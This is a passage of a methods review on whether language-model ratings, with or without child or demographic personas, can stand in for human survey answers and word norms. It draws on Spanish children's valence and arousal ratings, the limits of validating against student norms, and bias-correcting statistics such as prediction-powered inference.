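The Pew Research Center tested "digital twins", which are respondents that a model simulates from profiles of individual people. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026) reported that surveys of these twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same study, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026), explains that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

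Errors for different groups can cancel out in the overall result. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models simulate the votes of respondents to US election studies from 2012, 2016 and 2020. Claude's estimate of the overall Democratic vote was never off by more than 3.1 points, but its errors for large groups reached 10.8 points. If a model's estimate is 10 points too high for one half of the population and 10 points too low for the other, its overall estimate is right. For the same reason, a high correlation between simulated norms and the ratings of a mixed group doesn't show that the norms fit any one part of that group.

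#### How much a persona changes the answers

Some studies find that personas produce exaggerated answers, while others find that they have little effect. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tested a language model on questions from Pew's polls. Replacing the whole demographic identity in the prompt moved the answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably towards those of the new group. Traits related to race had the weakest effect. In *DOCKET* (2026), personas also had very little effect when models wrote public comments on proposed US regulations. The models spread their comments almost evenly over all parts of a regulation, whereas people concentrated on a few.

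The type of question probably explains part of the difference. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tested eleven models. They mostly preserved group differences in people's circumstances, which are closely related to income, age and education, but flattened or reversed many differences in attitudes. In six of the models, for example, simulated respondents of Mexican origin placed less importance on American ancestry than those of English origin, while real respondents showed the opposite pattern.

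Word ratings are more like attitudes than like circumstances such as owning a home. No one can tell from a person's income how pleasant they find the word "cauliflower", so a model's success at estimating who owns a home when given a persona is little reason to trust its valence ratings.

Evidence on age is particularly inconsistent. Santurkar and colleagues found that describing a group in the prompt improved agreement only modestly, but they did not include age groups in that test, as *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) notes. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) cites one study in which models simulated older Americans better than younger ones, and another in which Generation Z was among the groups models misportrayed most often. Neither of these two studies suggests that asking a model to answer as a young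 person is especially reliable, even if its default answers are sometimes closer to young people's.

### Why a persona can misportray or flatten a group

Critics of personas argue that these errors come from the way models learn. Text on the web rarely states its author's age or ethnicity. When a group's name does appear, the writer may be an outsider describing the group. A model that answers as a member of the group may therefore misportray it by repeating what other people think of it. Training also teaches the model to predict likely text, so it may give the typical member's answer every time, which makes the group's members seem more alike than they are.

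The part about misportrayal is convincing for children, who write so little themselves. The part about flattening needs a qualification, because pretraining alone should not cause it. In pretraining, the penalty for each word is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 60% of a group answers "yes" and 40% answers "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of .60 has an average penalty of

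−.6 × ln(.60) − .4 × ln(.40) = .67.

If it gives "yes" a probability of .99, the penalty is

−.6 × ln(.99) − .4 × ln(.01) = 1.85.

The model therefore does best when it reproduces the group's real split. Hou and Wang derive the same result for a squared-error penalty.

Flattening is more likely if the training text doesn't show how opinions vary within the group, or if later training makes the model as overconfident as text-davinci-003 was in the opinion polls. A researcher can also cause flattening by keeping only the model's most probable answer.

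A model that flattens the variety of answers within groups can also exaggerate the differences between them, so flattening is compatible with Pew's findings. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, a model that always gives each group's most common answer will show 100% and 0%, turning a 10-point difference into a 100-point one.

Flattening does less harm to norms than to polls, as long as the average stays correct. Suppose 60% of children rate a word 2 and 40% rate it 7. The norm is .6 × 2 + .4 × 7 = 4.0. If a model assigns these same probabilities to the two ratings, a researcher who weights each rating by its probability gets 4.0, but one who keeps only the most probable rating gets 2. Weighting can't correct misportrayal, because if the model misrepresents how children feel about a word, the average will be wrong.

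### Better results with data from real people

The best results for simulation come from studies that gave the model much more than a label. Hou and Wang describe a study by Park and colleagues of 1,052 US adults, in which a model predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey. With only demographic traits, it got 60.4% right. With an interview and the person's answers to other survey questions, it got 72.8% right, which is 92% of the rate at which people matched their own answers when they took the survey twice (79.5%). The gains were weaker for choices in economic games with real money.

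Another project, Twin-2K-500, reports similar accuracy for more than 2,000 people who had each answered over 500 questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which is generally critical of digital twins, reports that the project's twins got 72% of new questions right. That is 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answer when asked again.

These are good results, but in the study by Park and colleagues, demographic traits alone already reached 76% of people's consistency (60.4 / 79.5), so the interviews and survey answers added 16 percentage points to that ratio. Hou and Wang warn that if the interview already covers a test question, the model only has to look up the answer.

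Other research is less encouraging about twins but still supports using people's answers. *Necessary for What?* cites evidence that twins given hundreds of a person's answers respond much like twins given only demographic traits, with both answering like typical members of the person's group. But in the paper's own tests, a reference method that learned from respondents' answers recovered most of the group differences that the eleven models lost. It recovered fewer of the differences in attitudes than in circumstances.

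Researchers also disagree about the overall results. *Missing the Margins*, a review by Sen, Lutz and colleagues of 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups, found that 29% reached positive conclusions. Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measures. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* suggests that a prompt can predict more individuals correctly and still match the group's distribution of answers less closely. On vaccine safety, for instance, 26% of respondents chose the neutral option, but the models avoided it.

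For norms, the group's average matters more than any one person's answers. Avoiding the neutral option could be a problem here too, because many words are neutral to most people. A persona that turned mild feelings into strong ones would push the ratings of those words towards the ends of the scale.

Interviews may also not be worth the time if the researcher only wants word ratings. The interviews with children in the Norwegian study below took about 15 minutes each. In that time, a child could give about 50 ratings at the pace of the seven-year-olds in the Spanish norming study.

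### Simulated conversations with children

In *Evaluating LLMs on Generating Age-Appropriate Child-Like Conversations*, Hassan, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can write like Norwegian children. Five models, including GPT-4 and several built for Norwegian or other Scandinavian languages, answered ten questions about everyday topics such as favourite foods and toys, once as a five-year-old and once as a nine-year-old. The team mixed these ten texts with interviews from two real children. Ten teachers, counsellors and child welfare professionals then guessed each child's age, without knowing which texts were real.

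| Source of the text | Average guess, age 5 | Average guess, age 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Real child | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4 | 5.7 | 10.5 |
| GPTSW | 5.9 | 11.7 |
| NorBloom-7b | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| NorMistral-7b | 3.9 | 8.6 |
| RUTER-LLAMA-2-13b | 5.8 | 13.9 |

Hassan and colleagues conclude that most models write language that seems too advanced, because the professionals overestimated the age for seven of the ten generated texts. But the professionals also overestimated the age of the real older child by about three years (the paper gives that child's age as 9 in one place and 10 in another). Only one of the five models' texts seemed older than that child did, and the other four seemed younger.

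At age 5, four of the five generated texts did seem older than the real child, by 0.65 to 0.90 years. But only ten professionals guessed the ages, and their guesses for each of those texts had standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.3 years, so the gaps could be due to chance. Each model produced only one text per age, and a single child can't represent all five-year-olds.

Hassan and colleagues also compared the texts' vocabulary by computer and found little difference. Words in the real five-year-old's interview had an average age of acquisition of 3.5 years, and the models' averages were between 3.4 and 3.6. The answers differed more in length. GPT-4's answers as a five-year-old averaged 68 words, compared with 33 for the real child.

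Even a perfect imitation of a child's speech would not show that a model rates words as a child does. A model can write short sentences about toys because its training data contain many examples of childlike speech, including adults' imitations of it. Rating "fire" for arousal like a seven-year-old requires information about how arousing children that age find the word, which their speech may never reveal.

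### Children's ratings or adults' beliefs about children

Martínez and colleagues left open whether different instructions or further training could bring GPT-4o's ratings closer to children's. The later studies by Hugentobler and colleagues, Green and colleagues, and Hagihara and Miyazawa have not answered this, because none compared real children with a language model that was given a child persona or trained on children's ratings.

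The weakness of a persona such as "You are seven years old" is that most of the text about children in a model's training data was written by parents, teachers, novelists and other adults. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) argues that models have no access to respondents' actual beliefs, and that a demographic profile produces associations from their training. For children, those associations may largely be adults' beliefs about childhood.

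These beliefs could still be useful, because parents and teachers know a lot about children. They probably expect a seven-year-old to like "sweets" and dislike "injection", and are probably right. But they might expect a child to find "horror" and "fire" highly exciting, whereas the seven-year-olds in the Spanish study gave both words low arousal ratings. A persona that follows adults' expectations would predict children's ratings well for the easy words but badly for the words where researchers most need those ratings.

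#### Data that could tell them apart

To find out what a child persona represents, researchers would need three sets of human ratings for the same words: adults' own feelings, children's own feelings, and adults' guesses about how children feel. They would also need the model's ratings with an adult persona and with a child persona. For each word, they could then calculate three differences:

- real difference = children's rating − adults' own rating
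- believed difference = adults' guess about children − adults' own rating
- persona difference = rating as a child − rating as an adult

Suppose adults rate "fail" 6.5 for arousal and guess that seven-year-olds would rate it 7.5, but the children rate it 4.0. The believed difference is +1.0 and the real difference is −2.5. If the model's rating rises from 6.4 when it answers as an adult to 7.1 when it answers as a child, the persona difference is +0.7, which is closer to the believed difference than to the real one. The researchers would check whether, over many words, the persona differences correlate more with the believed differences or with the real ones.

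A test of a child persona should compare the differences between children's and adults' ratings, not just the ratings themselves. Adults' and children's valence ratings are so similar that a persona could correlate well with the children's ratings without changing the model's adult ratings at all. The largest Spanish adult norm correlates .79 with seven-year-olds' valence ratings and .89 with 13-year-olds', and a persona is useful only if it exceeds those correlations.

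Differences are noisier than ratings, because they contain the noise of both groups. If both groups' ratings have about the same spread, the reliability of the differences is

(average reliability of the two groups − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation).

Seven-year-olds' valence ratings have a reliability of .89. If the adult norm's reliability is about .97, as in another Spanish norm, the result is (.93 − .79) / (1 − .79) = .67. The same calculation gives about .84 for arousal, where adults and seven-year-olds disagree much more. The existing ratings are therefore good enough for this test.

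Only the adults' guesses are missing. If fifteen adults rated all 1,406 words, they would produce about 21,000 ratings per property, which would take roughly 21 hours in total at 1,000 ratings an hour. The researchers should also collect some new ratings from children, because the Spanish ones are public and may be in a model's training data.

#### Testing examples and further training

Examples and further training could give a model more than adults' beliefs about children, since they can include children's own ratings. A researcher could train one copy of a model on seven-year-olds' ratings of 1,000 words and another copy on adults' ratings of the same words, then test both on the remaining 406. The adult copy is needed as a control because training on any ratings can teach a model how to use the scale. If the child-trained copy predicted the real differences between children and adults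 on new words, it would have learned something about children's judgments.

For arousal, the trained model should also have to beat a very simple rule. Seven-year-olds' arousal ratings mostly follow how much they like a word, with a correlation of about √.62 = .79. GPT-4o's valence ratings correlate .73 with theirs. If the errors are unrelated, GPT-4o's default *valence* ratings should correlate with the seven-year-olds' *arousal* ratings at about

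.79 × .73 = .58,

compared with −.04 for its arousal ratings. Anyone could check this estimate with the public data. It suggests that a researcher could predict young children's arousal ratings much better just by using a different column of GPT-4o's existing output, with no persona at all. But choosing that column requires knowing how children answered the question, and that knowledge came from asking them.

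## When simulated norms are valid for the people being studied

Simulated norms that are good enough for one study can be useless for another. A researcher who tests whether children recognise pleasant words faster needs to know which words children find pleasant, and one who studies retired people needs to know how retired people feel about those words. A study's target population is the people it aims to draw conclusions about, and the demographic validity of a set of norms is how well it represents their judgments. How much demographic validity a study needs depends on how it uses the norms.

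### What a check against student ratings shows

Researchers usually check simulated norms against published human norms, most of which came from students. Martínez and colleagues compared GPT-4o's familiarity estimates with six sets of Spanish ratings. Five came from university students in Spain, and the sixth from students and other adults in Argentina. A high correlation with norms like these shows that a model's ratings agree with students' ratings. Using it as evidence that the model's ratings are valid for people in general is circular, because it assumes that students represent everyone else.

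In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) use the term "validate-then-simulate" for showing that a model matches people in one setting, then using the model alone in a related setting. They argue that a partial check can't rule out systematic bias in the unchecked cases, so the strategy suits exploratory work better than final tests of a hypothesis. They cite a study by Cui and colleagues, who reran 156 published experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

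Ratings from the target population are the best solution. If there are none, it helps to know how closely the target population agrees with the people who did give ratings. Suppose a model's ratings correlate *a* with students' ratings, and students' ratings correlate *b* with retired people's ratings of the same words. The model's correlation with the retired people must then be at least

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

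If *a* is .85 and *b* is .90, the minimum correlation is .54. This minimum falls quickly as the groups' ratings diverge. GPT-4o's arousal ratings correlate .76 with the largest Spanish adult norm, and that norm correlates −.14 with seven-year-olds' ratings. From these two figures alone, GPT-4o's correlation with the seven-year-olds could be anywhere between about −.75 and .54.

Behavioural data can also extend the evidence beyond students. Martínez and colleagues found that GPT-4o's familiarity estimates correlated .76 with how accurately Spanish people recognised 44,853 words in a large crowdsourced experiment. This suggests that the estimates are useful for a broader public, but it doesn't show how well they fit any particular age group.

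### Whether a rough ordering is enough

Researchers often use norms only to choose or match materials, so somewhat inaccurate ratings may be good enough. Trott writes that the accuracy a study needs depends on the researcher's goals, and Martínez and colleagues consider simulated norms particularly useful for properties that a study only has to control. Researchers have also long used norms from the wrong group. Sabater and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments on how children process emotional words, researchers chose the words using adults' ratings.

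Suppose a researcher needs pleasant and unpleasant words for an experiment with seven-year-olds in Spain. GPT-4o's valence ratings correlate at .73 with the seven-year-olds' ratings, so a straight-line fit accounts for 53% (.73²) of the variation in the children's ratings. The largest adult norm correlates at .79 and accounts for 62%. Because the children's averages contain some noise, even perfect ratings would account for only about 89%.

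These percentages don't show how often the researcher would choose badly, but a rough calculation can. Take two words that a norm places *d* standard deviations apart. If the ratings are approximately normally distributed, the probability that the children's averages put the two words in the same order is

Φ(*rd* / √(2(1 − *r*²))),

where *r* is the norm's correlation with the children's ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Guessing would give 50%.

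| Ratings used to choose the words | Variation shared with seven-year-olds | Correct order, words 2 SD apart | Correct order, words 0.5 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence, GPT-4o | 53% | 93% | 65% |
| Valence, largest adult norm | 62% | 97% | 68% |
| Arousal, GPT-4o | 0.2% | 48% | 49% |
| Arousal, largest adult norm | 2% | 42% | 48% |

A rough ordering by valence can separate clearly pleasant words from clearly unpleasant ones, but it can't support fine distinctions. GPT-4o's arousal ratings are no better than guessing, so lists of "exciting" and "calm" words based on them would be close to arbitrary for these children. The adult norm would be slightly worse than guessing, so this failure is not specific to simulated norms.

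Matching on valence would also work reasonably well, because errors on individual words partly cancel out. The children's rating of a word typically differs from the value predicted from GPT-4o's rating by √(1 − .53) × 1.60 = 1.1 points, where 1.60 is the standard deviation of the children's averages. The children's average ratings of two matched lists of 30 words would typically differ by only 1.1 × √(2/30) = .28 points.

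Matching on arousal could go badly wrong. Suppose the researcher wants pleasant and unpleasant words that are equally arousing, so that any difference in the children's responses must come from valence. Seven-year-olds' arousal ratings closely follow their valence ratings, rising about .63 points for each point of valence, so lists that differ by 4 points in valence will also differ by roughly 2.5 points in arousal. Matching on GPT-4o's arousal ratings would probably do little to prevent this, because they reflect adult standards and are unrelated to the children's ratings.

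The seven-year-olds may have misunderstood the arousal scale. If so, their own ratings are also a poor guide, and the researcher has no good arousal norm for this age. For valence, the children's ratings are the obvious choice for the 1,406 words that have them, and other norms are worth considering only for the remaining words.

### Substituting simulated norms in an analysis

A more direct way to test whether simulated norms suit a purpose is to run the same analysis with human norms and with simulated ones. Trott introduced this substitution analysis for GPT-4's ratings. When GPT-4's ratings replaced people's in an analysis of what makes words iconic, no predictor's effect changed direction, but the effects of word frequency, age of acquisition and sensory experience changed significantly in size. The simple correlation between valence and arousal did change direction, from .31 in the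 human ratings to −.16 in GPT-4's, so a researcher studying that relationship would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

Mangiaterra and colleagues tested whether ratings of metaphors could predict how people process them. In the first experiment, people decided as quickly as they could whether each of 64 metaphors made sense. They responded faster to familiar metaphors, and GPT-4o's familiarity ratings and human ones each explained about 30% of the variation in response times. AIC, a measure of fit for which lower is better and a difference of about 2 means little, was 1329 with the human ratings, 1331 with GPT-4o's and 1347 with GPT-4o-mini's. Ratings from GPT-3.5-turbo and from the ChatGPT website did not predict response times.

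The second experiment measured the N400, a brain response that appears about 400 milliseconds after a word and is usually weaker for familiar expressions. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted it at electrodes over the middle and back of the head, while human familiarity ratings predicted it there and at the front. Human imageability ratings predicted the response in both areas, but no model's did in either. GPT-4o's imageability ratings for these metaphors correlated .65 with people's, so even a fairly good correlation doesn't guarantee that simulated norms will work in an analysis.

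However, when the analysis also included other human ratings, such as how distant the two concepts in a metaphor are, human imageability ratings no longer predicted the brain response either. A researcher who ran only this fuller analysis would have reached the same conclusion about imageability with human or model-generated ratings.

All the human ratings came from university students, and the article does not give the ages of the people whose response times and brain responses it analyses. If those people were also students, the test could not have revealed a demographic skew, because the ratings and the responses came from the same kind of people. A substitution test for children would need children's responses. For example, a researcher could check whether GPT-4o's valence ratings predict seven-year-olds' response times as well as other seven-year-olds' ratings do.

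### Losing the differences between raters

A human norm usually comes with a standard deviation, which shows how much the raters disagreed. Simulated norms generally give one number per word, and Mangiaterra and colleagues write that researchers still need human participants to study individual variation.

The Spanish children often disagreed widely in their ratings. The reliability of these ratings implies that seven-year-olds' valence ratings of a word typically have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points on the 9-point scale. Some of the disagreement was between girls and boys. Across all ages, girls rated 74 words as negative that boys rated as neutral or positive. Many of the largest differences were for animals, such as "snake" and "spider", or for words related to violence, such as "gun". A single rating for "spider" could make it look like a suitable neutral word for a whole class,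 although many of the girls dislike it.

A model's probabilities for different ratings don't solve this. For "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5-turbo's probabilities imply a standard deviation of about .46 points. But these probabilities describe the model's uncertainty about the next token, so a probability of 77% for the answer 2 doesn't mean that 77% of people would choose it.

Sampling many answers from one model raises a similar problem. Conde and colleagues ask how researchers should analyse 100 answers to the same question. The answers might resemble one person's answers on different occasions, or each might be closer to an average of several people's answers. Treating them as answers from 100 people would make the norm look far more precise than it is, because collecting more answers reduces random noise but not the model's bias.

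### Collecting ratings from the target population

Conde and colleagues recommend checking simulated norms against new human ratings for about 1,000 words, or at least several hundred. Fewer words can be enough if they cover the whole range of the scale.

Correlations from short word lists are imprecise. With 50 words, a correlation of .73 has a 95% confidence interval from about .57 to .84. With 300 words, the interval is .67 to .78.

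The 10 to 15 raters per word that are usually enough for adults are too few for young children. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability of .9 with seven-year-olds would take about 32 children per word for valence and 81 for arousal. A set of 300 words would require 9,600 valence ratings, or about 69 children if each rates 140 words. A researcher could use fewer children by correcting the correlation for noise.

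The next step is to compare the model with a human baseline. Conde and colleagues suggest that simulated norms are of little use as a replacement when their correlation with human norms is below .7, and that the agreement between human datasets is a good target. GPT-4o's correlation of .73 with seven-year-olds' valence ratings is just above the .7 threshold. For the target, Sabater and colleagues cite two French studies whose valence ratings from seven-year-olds correlated .79 with each other. GPT-4o falls somewhat short of this, while the largest Spanish adult norm matches it, although the French studies used different words.

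#### Recalibrating or training the model

If the model does poorly, the new ratings can help to improve its output. The simplest method is to fit a line that predicts the children's ratings from the model's:

predicted rating = *a* + *b* × model's rating

This corrects ratings that are too high overall or too spread out, but it leaves the words in the same order when *b* is positive. Adding another predictor can change the order, and GPT-4o's valence rating would be an obvious one to add for seven-year-olds' arousal.

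Further training can change the ratings more. Clark and colleagues trained models on how well people had remembered 527 words. The models' estimates then explained 53 to 59% of the variation in how well people remembered the other words in the dataset, compared with almost none before training. But for reading times measured by eye-tracking, two of the three models the team could evaluate did worse after training.

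Conde and colleagues suggest that further training may be especially useful for hard-to-reach populations. Clark and colleagues did not test whether a few hundred examples can teach a model how one group's judgments differ from another's. Whichever method researchers use, they need to test it on words not used in the fitting or training.

### Correcting the model's bias in an average

Sometimes a researcher doesn't need a rating for each word, only an average over many words or the strength of a relationship. Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human ratings with a large set of model ratings for this purpose. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it as a general method, building on a much older technique from survey statistics called the difference estimator. For an average, the formula is

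estimate = model's average for the unrated words + average of (human rating − model's rating) for the rated words.

The second part measures the model's bias and removes it. Suppose a researcher wants to know how pleasant seven-year-olds find the vocabulary of a reading course. Children rate 100 words drawn at random from the course, and a model rates those 100 and the other 2,000. The model's average is 5.2 for the 2,000 words and 5.1 for the 100, while the children's average for the 100 is 5.7. The estimate is

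5.2 + (5.7 − 5.1) = 5.8.

The model's ratings alone would have given 5.2. The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(*s*²<sub>difference</sub> / *n* + *s*²<sub>model</sub> / *N*),

where *n* is the number of words with human ratings, *N* is the number without, and the two *s*² are the variances of the differences and of the model's ratings. If both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6 and correlate .73, the variance of the differences is 2 × 1.6² × (1 − .73) = 1.38. The interval is then 5.8 ± .24. With the children's ratings alone, it would be 5.7 ± .31, and the researcher would need about 170 rated words instead of 100 to get it down to ±.24.

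A bad model makes the estimate less precise, but not biased. With arousal ratings that correlate −.04 with the children's and a standard deviation of 1.28 for both, the interval would be ±.37, compared with ±.25 for the children's ratings alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that avoids this loss of precision by multiplying all the model's ratings by a weight. Any weight fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, and a good choice makes it at least as precise as the human ratings alone. In the valence example, a weight of .7 would narrow the interval to ±.22. For arousal, the best weight would be close to zero, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the children's ratings.

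These guarantees depend on how the researcher collects the ratings. The rated words must be a random sample of the same vocabulary as the unrated words. The 1,406 Spanish words that children learn early would not be a random sample of the vocabulary in most books. The model must also not have learned from the ratings used to correct it, and published ratings may be in its training data. If the same small sample must both train the model and correct its bias, researchers can split it into parts and predict the ratings in each part with a model trained on the others. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) found that this gave narrower intervals than setting aside half of the data for training.

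The method corrects the average rating but not the ratings of individual words, so researchers can't use it to choose which words to put in a list. It also moves the estimate towards the judgments of whoever gave the ratings, so if students rate the 100 words, the result is a better estimate of students' judgments. Hullman and colleagues add that the gains may be modest when people's responses vary a lot.

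The same principle applies to people as well as words. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes the "mixed subjects design" of Broska, Howes and van Loon, which combines people's responses with a model's predicted responses. For studies with several questions, *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses how to decide which questions benefit most from human answers. In a norming study with seven-year-olds, this would probably mean collecting more ratings of arousal than of valence.

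### What to report about the raters

Conde and colleagues recommend reporting the model, the exact prompt and settings such as temperature. They prefer fully open models where these perform well enough, because other researchers can then repeat the procedure exactly. They also advise telling participants if their ratings will help train a model, and letting them refuse.

Their guide has much more to say about choosing words, models and prompts than about choosing raters. The same is true of the recommendations by Mangiaterra and colleagues, which cover models, materials, properties and prompts but not who should supply the human ratings. A paper that uses simulated norms should therefore also report:

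- the target population of the study
- the age, country, native language and education of the people whose ratings it used as a check, and how it recruited them
- the number of raters per item and the reliability of the averages, separately for each group
- the model's correlation and mean error for each group, with a human baseline for the same items
- whose ratings the researchers used to choose the prompt or train the model
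- how much the human raters disagreed about each item.

For the Spanish valence norms, a short version could read: "GPT-4o (August 2024 version) generated these norms at temperature 0, using a Spanish prompt with six example words and no persona. They correlate at .83 with ratings by students in Spain (14,027 words) and at .73 with ratings by seven-year-olds in the Madrid region (1,406 words, at least 25 ratings each). The largest adult norm correlates at .79 with the children's ratings. The generated norms were not checked separately for older adults."
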